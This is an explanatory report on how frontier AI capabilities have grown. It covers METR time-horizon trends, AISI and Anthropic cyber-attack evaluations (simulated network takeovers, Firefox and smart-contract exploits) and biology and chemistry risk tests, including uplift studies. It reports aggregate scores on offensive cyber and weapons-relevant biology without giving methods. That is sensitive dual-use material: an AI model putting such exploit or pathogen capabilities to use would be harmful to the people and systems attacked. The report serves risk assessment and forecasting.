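If progress is steady, each record should fall near the line that earlier models had set. One way to check is to start the line at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published its first estimate, and extend it at a given doubling time d. A later model's distance from the line, in doublings, is

log₂(h / h₀) − days / d

where h₀ is Sonnet's horizon and the days run from Sonnet's release. A distance of +1 means that the model's horizon was twice as long as expected.

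The calculation for the seven-month line uses the first suite up to Opus 4.5 and the revised suite after that. The calculation for the 131-day line uses only the revised suite.

| Model | Days after Sonnet | Distance from 7-month line | Distance from 131-day line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 135 | +0.3 | |
| GPT-5 | 164 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 268 | +0.4 | |
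| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 407 | at least +2.1 | at least +0.9 |

All seven models were above the seven-month line, the first four by about half a doubling or less. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared the same four with METR's prediction and found them one to three months early, or 0.1 to 0.4 doublings. A run of small gaps in the same direction was a sign that the slope had changed, though any one of them could easily be dismissed as noise.

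In early 2025, METR announced a trend in which task length doubles every seven months. The trend predicted 2.3 hours for Opus 4.5, which is within that model's error interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. It predicted 3.1 hours for Opus 4.6 and 3.8 hours for Mythos Preview, both below the bottom of those models' intervals. By early 2026, the trend's predictions were too low by about a factor of four.

The line with a 131-day doubling time fits better. It predicts 6.2 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.6 hours for Mythos Preview, both above the lower limits of the models' intervals (5.3 and 8.5 hours). The Mythos Preview prediction is only just above its limit, but the slope is uncertain too. With a doubling time of 107 days, the fast end of METR's interval, the line reaches 14 hours at the release of Mythos Preview. This test is weaker than the first for every model except Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because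 METR had used the earlier models' results to estimate the slope.

The excess for Opus 4.6 may be smaller than it looks. METR has published about 15% of its tasks. When it recalculated the model's horizon without them, the figure fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is 0.2 doublings above the 131-day line instead of 0.9. The model had done unusually well on a few published research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate, but they still show that a record can depend heavily on a few tasks.

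The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happens because the formula uses one slope for all task lengths, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point towards longer tasks. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings, which is most of the distance between Opus 4.6 and the faster line.

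An earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell below the trend instead. Released in May 2024, it had a horizon of 9.2 minutes on the first suite, with an interval of 4.2 to 18.1. A straight line on a logarithmic chart between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes through 22 minutes at that date, so GPT-4o's horizon was less than half the trend value and outside the band. The horizon had less than doubled in the 14 months since GPT-4, then rose sixfold in the nine and a half months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across both periods, the average was almost exactly seven months per doubling, so METR's first chart could still look regular.

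### The jump that came with reasoning models

In between, developers began releasing reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tested whether progress sped up at that point. It used four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code.

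Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve will always match past data at least as well as a simpler one, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, measured its error over the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated this.

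On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted results less accurately than curves that allow for acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single line fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not concentrated on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could have missed a change.

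The method behind the ECI makes it possible to put a rough size on the jump. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the ability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. Models that have never taken the same test can then share a scale. The calculation contains no dates, so nothing in it forces ability to rise smoothly with time. Yet the leading models improved along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

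On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored 2.09 in February 2025, a gain of about 0.25 units a year. Among reasoning models, o1-mini scored 2.16 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, a gain of about 0.54 units a year. The second rate is a little over twice the first, which agrees with Epoch AI's later result. A line drawn through the GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 scores gives about 1.97 for the date of o1-mini's release, so o1-mini scored roughly 0.2 units above the earlier trend.

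Ho and colleagues also found that ability on this scale tracks the logarithm of the time horizon closely, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). In minutes, the relation is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

so 0.2 units correspond to about one doubling. The result depends on the comparison. Measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 1.81 in June 2024, o1-mini gained 0.35 units in under three months, or nearly two doublings. Each of these lines rests on two models, so the jump could easily have been somewhat smaller or larger.

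### Whether a jump and a steeper line count as gradual

A jump of one or two doublings is small compared with the 16 doublings since GPT-2. It was also much smaller than a jump that would defeat a warning system, in which a model goes from failing nearly every task to passing nearly all of them. Models before the jump could already do short versions of the same work, and models after it could do versions a few times longer. The time horizon is good evidence for the narrow claim that scores rise without large unexplained jumps.

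The change in growth rate is less reassuring because it gives developers less time to prepare. In March 2025, a developer that expected trouble three doublings ahead would have counted on having 21 months. At the November 2026 rate, three doublings take about 11 months, with an interval of six to 15 months. METR noted in its first report that the doubling time in 2024 might have been three to five months, but it had only six data points for that period and kept seven months as its main estimate. The faster growth became clear only after several models had followed the new trend.

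The data also don't settle whether growth sped up once or has kept accelerating. In Epoch AI's comparison, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines. Two straight lines imply that growth has settled at a new constant rate, which people can plan around. If growth is still accelerating, every fitted doubling time will be too long by the time anyone uses it. METR had found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, but most of those data came from before the speed-up. Epoch AI also cannot say which of several developments caused it. Within a few months, developers had increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power per answer, and started training them to reason in writing.

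Some of the apparent acceleration could come from how task difficulty is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR had assumed. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes far less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the revised suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, so about three of the four doublings between them fell in the range where difficulty barely rises. Time horizons may have grown faster in that range without models improving any faster than before.

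This explanation cannot account for the later growth. Every record since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above 30 minutes, where Fithian found no easy stretch, and the horizon has grown faster in that range. From Sonnet to Opus 4.6 it doubled every 97 days, or every 122 days using the lower figure for Opus 4.6 of 7 hours 11 minutes. The ECI, which does not use human completion times, also accelerated.

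Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader objection. Calling one model a big leap and another a small increment requires a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. No measure of AI ability has that property, and Lewis suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may be an artefact that the two measures share. If so, both the speed-up and the straight line before it are doubtful, since they depend on the same axis. The objection has less force for predicting when a model will be able to finish a week-long task. That prediction needs a scale with a stable link to the task, but its units need not be equal.

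The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that work without checkable answers may not have sped up in the same way. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks.

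METR's November update included some work of this kind. In one task, models designed an AI evaluation for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. A year earlier, the staff had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", but METR judged none of the designs good enough to use, according to Faisal. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend or to estimate when models will match its own researchers.

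## How have cyber-attack scores changed from one model to the next?

Cyber-attack scores are a harder test of the view that scores rise gradually than METR's time horizons are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors on several cyber tests. AISI has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, so its records show how earlier models did on similar tasks.

### Four levels of difficulty

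AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. An apprentice task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert task typically requires more than ten years. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models succeeded in under 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024, and 50% by late 2025.

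No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Models first completed expert tasks while they were still failing at least half of their attempts at apprentice tasks, as one would expect if ability were spreading gradually from easier tasks to harder ones.

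The expert scores seem to have climbed much faster than the apprentice scores, but AISI let models use more tokens on the expert tasks. In its charts, the limit was 50 million tokens per attempt for the two upper levels and 2.5 million for the two lower ones, so the 73% score partly reflects the higher limit.

Scores also depend on the software around a model. AISI spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and structure it used with one leading model, and the model's score on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic set-up needed.

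### A time horizon for cyber tasks

AISI also applies METR's method to its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks that each test a skill such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Its main measure is the 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

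Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the budget is this low because a fixed budget makes old and new models comparable, and because without one the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon for them.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from leaving out the slower early years. The February estimate starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, while the eight-month trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, when models could manage cyber tasks of less than ten minutes.

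The February estimate was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period, although METR uses different tasks and a slightly different set of models.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Only six tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the token limit, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

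By a rough calculation, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would have grown to about 27 minutes by April 2026 with an eight-month doubling time, or about 40 minutes with a 4.7-month doubling time. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line when it came out, but even a line four times as high would have reached less than three hours, and Mythos Preview was completing eight-hour tasks without a failure. AISI can't give a precise horizon for either new model because its longest task takes 12 hours. It said in May that it was too early to know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

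### How the token limit affects the trend

The limit of 2.5 million tokens holds back newer models more than older ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. One benchmark was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI had given to ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Mythos Preview. All ten models' scores were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, twenty times the budget AISI uses for its time horizons.

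McFadyen and colleagues then separated the progress between models into three parts. On the capture-the-flag tasks, later models solved more tasks, with the biggest gains on hard ones, solved them more reliably over repeated attempts, and used fewer tokens per solution. On most of the other benchmarks, the gains in tasks solved and reliability were more consistent than the reductions in token use.

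A trend measured at a low token budget can understate how fast scores are rising. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget changed how fast frontier models appeared to improve, and The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported that progress looked much faster at higher budgets. The 4.7-month doubling time was measured at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so it can't be treated as a general rate of progress. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

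A fixed token limit can also exaggerate a jump in scores. Suppose one model needs three million tokens to finish a task and its successor needs two million. With a limit of 2.5 million, the first model fails every time and the successor passes every time, though it uses only a third fewer tokens. In a similar case, GPT-5.5 did not reach 100% on the sixth long task under the limit, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Some of the leap in April 2026 may come from models that had become efficient enough to finish within the limit.

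Many models from before November 2025 soon stopped making progress, no matter how many tokens they had. In work with the security firm Irregular, AISI found that models since then could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. This early sign appeared about five months before Mythos Preview. Tests with larger budgets would have detected it, but a test with a small fixed budget could not.

### The Last Ones, step by step

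The tasks in the narrow suite test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The model starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps to take control of the entire network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success shows that a model can attack small, poorly protected networks.

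No model released before 2026 completed AISI's multi-step cyber-attack test. GPT-4o, the oldest model AISI tested, stopped making progress well before its limit of 10 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sonnet 4.5 levelled off within 100 million tokens, probably because it couldn't do the remaining steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the test, in three of its ten attempts.

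The change from no full solves to three is consistent with a small improvement in the success rate at each step. Under the chain model from earlier, if all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an average of 16 steps before the first failure would mean that Opus 4.6 succeeded at about 95.3% of steps, and an average of 22 would mean 97.6% for Mythos Preview. Their chances of finishing the whole chain would be 21% and 46%, so in ten attempts each, we would expect about two full solves from Opus 4.6 and four or five from Mythos Preview. The actual results, zero and three, were a little lower but well within the range of chance.

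On this reading, halving the error rate per step was enough to produce the first full solve. The percentages are only illustrative, because steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them. But evaluators who tracked the number of steps completed saw Opus 4.6 get halfway, and its ten failed attempts at the full task did not rule out a 25% success rate.

Halving the error rate in two months is still fast. As recently as December 2025, AISI had reported that frontier models struggled with multi-stage attacks. That finding came from a different cyber range with nine targets, and AISI had published results for the first three. Models were improving on the easiest of these, but their success rates on the other two remained low.

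### Two versions of the same model

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier checkpoint. It also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial part. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier checkpoint, but did not complete Cooling Tower.

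With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the difference between the checkpoints. If both were equally capable, a combined gain at least this large across the two ranges would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. AISI concluded that a notable jump can happen without the release of a new model.

AISI's first published results were for the earlier, weaker checkpoint. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the stronger one to its partners on 7 April, the day it announced the model. When people read AISI's results that month, selected companies were therefore already using a version that was about twice as likely to finish the range.

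The difference between versions also confused the public debate about the size of the jump. Some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and for the early checkpoint they were nearly right. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of its general index's method, and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The fifteen benchmarks include AISI's own tests, so the index is not fully independent of AISI's findings.

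Someone planning by the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026, seven months later than it appeared, which is a long time at this pace.

The next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, made a smaller advance. Anthropic released it in June 2026 and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as building exploits. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. This is some evidence of a single large step followed by ordinary progress, but one successor is too few to confirm that pattern.

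### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The largest jump was in exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw in a program. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. The model found 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. The researchers then asked the model to exploit the flaws they had reported, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

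One month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 attempts. Both models worked on a copy of one part of Firefox, without the browser's other defences, so neither figure measures success against a browser in normal use.

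The table compares the two models on this test and others. The crash test, also Anthropic's, covers about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and grades the worst failure a model can cause, from a basic crash at level 1 to complete control of the program at level 5. ExploitGym is a public benchmark of 898 known flaws. In CyberGym, the model has to trigger a known flaw after reading a description of it.

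| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Crash test, levels 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| ExploitGym, exploits of the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Crash test, level 5 | 0 | 10 |

The scores of the same two models can differ by a quarter on one test and by a factor of ninety on another. The differences are small on tests that give credit for early stages of an attack, such as triggering a flaw or completing some of the steps, and large on tests that require a finished exploit. Progress on parts of a task should produce this pattern when some tests give credit only for completing the whole task.

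However, marking explains less of the Firefox result than of the others. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model, describes a formal version of the Firefox test with 250 attempts. If both counts are out of 250, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 72%. If the test were a chain of ten or more equally hard steps, the error rate per step would have to fall by a factor of 12 to 15 to produce that rise. The same model's results on The Last Ones imply that the error rate per step only halved.

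A single bottleneck fits the Firefox result better. Opus 4.6 could turn only one of the flaws into a working exploit, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview could exploit four. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, which it picked out on almost every attempt regardless of where it started, so the 181 exploits are mostly repetitions of two successes. The gap between the models is four to one when measured by the number of flaws each could exploit.

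The test may also have hidden some ability in the older models. When Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws, Mythos Preview remained well ahead, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. Anthropic thinks, based on a few transcripts, that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise those two flaws but not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

Opus 4.6 never reached level 5 on the crash test in about 7,000 runs, though it reached level 3 once. With that many runs, its zero is more reliable than most, and its true rate of reaching level 5 is below about 0.04% at 95% confidence. Mythos Preview reached level 5 ten times, a rate of about 0.14%. That is still rare, but small samples can't explain the difference.

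Mythos Preview hardly stands out from the trend when attacks are measured in dollars. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models could steal from simulated copies of 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model. The amount stolen had been doubling every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 0.7 months since then. At that pace, a 75% gain takes less than a month. However, the total is a poor guide to skill because it depends heavily on a few valuable contracts.

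Models seem to have improved more gradually at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers, who used it to secure important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws made public by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million of free use, so the rise may reflect more searching as well as a more capable model. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploiting them.

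### Which signs came before Mythos Preview

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in finding and exploiting flaws, and AISI called it a step up in an area where performance was already improving rapidly. Either description could be true even if earlier models had shown some of the same ability.

On the Firefox test, an earlier model had already produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic published that result a month before it announced Mythos Preview. Finding this early sign took many attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, because ten attempts would probably have produced no successes. No earlier model had any recorded success at taking complete control in the crash test or at fully solving either of AISI's two ranges.

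Models had partial success on nearly every test. Opus 4.6 could find flaws in Firefox, get halfway through The Last Ones and cause hundreds of low-level crashes. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and divides an exploit into 16 abilities grouped in five levels. Every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress on the next stage, and Mythos Preview was the first to complete the whole sequence reliably, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws.

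No numerical forecast was accurate. AISI had said that its fitted curve was not a prediction, but extending it would have given a far lower result than Mythos Preview achieved. Anthropic did not specifically train the model to build exploits and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Its index of general ability also began rising faster at Mythos Preview, though how much faster depended on the data and method. A forecast from the index's earlier values would therefore probably have been too low as well.

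The closest to a correct forecast was a qualitative one from Ben Asher and colleagues, who wrote in March that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last "very long". They were right, but they gave no date to test the forecast against.

Under the generous rule for what counts as a precursor, Mythos Preview had one. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two months earlier, and had partial successes. Its Firefox results had been public for 32 days when Mythos Preview was released. For exploits of this kind, models went from the first faint success to a reliable ability in a single generation.

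Some of the evidence also came too late to serve as a warning. Researchers released ExploitGym and ExploitBench only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, when existing public tests had become too easy to measure that model. Opus 4.6's 15 successes on ExploitGym would have been a stronger warning than its two on Firefox, because ExploitGym covers a much larger and more varied set of flaws.

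## How have biology and chemistry scores changed from one model to the next?

Claude Mythos Preview made a large advance on cyber tests in April 2026 but a smaller one in biology, where models had been outscoring human experts on written questions for about two years. Evaluators can't let a model build a weapon the way they can let it carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, so they rely on question sets, written plans and harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work. Results from these tests are harder to connect to real danger than results from simulated attacks. Developers have published much less about chemistry than about biology.

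### When models passed the experts

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Its human baselines are the scores of people with doctorates or similar professional experience, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models from 2022 scored roughly 23%, about 40% below the baseline. A model first passed the baseline in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best score was roughly 61%, about 60% above it.

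Chemistry scores rose later than biology scores. In December 2025, AISI said that chemistry was quickly catching up with biology and that models outperform experts with doctorates in both subjects.

AISI also tests skills closer to laboratory work. The table shows when a model first passed the mark on each test.

| Test | Mark to pass | First model to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts' 38% | Early 2024 |
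| Written troubleshooting | Experts' 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Writing a workable protocol | 5 out of 10 for feasibility | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | Experts' 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

A protocol is step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An AI judge grades the models' protocols, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. AISI carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grades.

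Models passed these marks over about a year and a half, roughly in order of difficulty. They became good at written troubleshooting about a year before they became good at troubleshooting from images, so the earlier success would count as a precursor of the later one. The improvement on images may have been quick, though, since AISI reports that models' advice about them was far worse than a doctoral student's until shortly before.

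AISI keeps the models anonymous, so outsiders can't match a rise in its charts to a particular release. The best models are also approaching the maximum score on the written troubleshooting test. They score almost 90% higher than the experts, which would be about 83% of the marks on the biology questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best public series of scores for named models comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, created it with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions describe practical problems in virology experiments, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, which announced the test in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the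 experts.

Claude had also passed the experts by then. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its models had gone from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. Most of the published scores therefore come from after models passed the experts, so they show more about how far models have moved beyond the experts than about how they caught up.

The table combines scores from several testers. The Opus 4.5 score comes from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scores come from *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

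| Model | Date | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 43.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 48% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 48.3% | |
| GPT-5.5, before release | Apr 2026 | 52.0% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 57.4% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Aug–Sep 2026 | | 58% |

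Anthropic updated its implementation of the test to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort. The update raised Mythos 5's score by three points and lowered Opus 5's by four, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. A gap of three or four points between models tested under different conditions is therefore weak evidence that one knows more virology.

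The choice of questions adds to the uncertainty. If the 322 questions were a random sample of practical virology problems, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all the models answer the same questions. Even so, the scores since April 2026 look flat.

For Google's models, SecureBio's comparison with individual experts is more informative than a single score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT, and GPT-5.5 was the second. No later model can improve on that result, so the comparison is no longer useful for tracking progress.

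### When a refusal looks like ignorance

A model that declines to answer a question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested with the developer's biological content filter switched off, refused almost none. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

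The way an evaluator treats refusals can even reverse a trend. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about knowledge that few specialists have, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. The first two figures leave out the roughly 16% of questions that those models refused. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would have scored about 47% and 48%, both below GPT-5.5.

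Anthropic avoids much of this problem by testing "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the safety training that makes them refuse. It used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert tests and some of its automated tests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

### Can a model replace a leading specialist?

Question sets mostly provide evidence about Anthropic's lower threshold for biology and chemistry, which is whether a model can help with known weapons. The company has treated its recent models as having reached that threshold. The higher threshold is whether a model can replace the rare experts needed for new weapons, and most of the evidence on it comes from small groups of people who work with a model and grade the result.

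Anthropic asks experts to rate a model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it resembles a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world leader in the field. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same as the earlier model or lower. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4.

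The chemistry result comes from three experts. Two considered Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a score of 0. With only three experts and this much disagreement, a real improvement between two models could easily go unnoticed.

Anthropic also gave five biologists 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease, each with help from an expert in using language models. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. The model apparently made up for most of the generalists' lack of expertise, though the specialists still caught technical problems that it missed.

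A later exercise gives one of the few direct comparisons between successive models. Graders estimated how long it would have taken to reproduce the teams' work without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports estimates of 8.4 working days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 15 days for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. That is a 79% increase in about seven weeks, but the estimates are guesses, because nobody reproduced the work without the model. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

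Mowshowitz called the results a modest improvement and agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. But he doubted that this method would catch a sudden change in advance, because someone might find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. Those weaknesses have persisted through several releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did not improve on several of the failings that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

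An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but criticised the evidence. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment. The reviewers estimated that human participants in an automated test of designing genetic sequences had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability.

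### Has help to people risen with the scores?

High scores matter for safety if they enable people to do dangerous things that they couldn't do before. Uplift studies measure whether they do.

Early trials found that AI models did little to help people plan biological attacks. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, who planned parts of an attack on paper. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND trial published the same year also found no significant difference, but its participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

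Later studies of written and computer-based work found larger effects. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology experiment. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with a model would have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight biology benchmarks and found that those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one (2.63 to 6.87).

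The novices in that study still did worse than the models alone, so they didn't get all the useful information the models could provide. A better model may help people less than its scores suggest if they don't know what to ask or can't tell good advice from bad.

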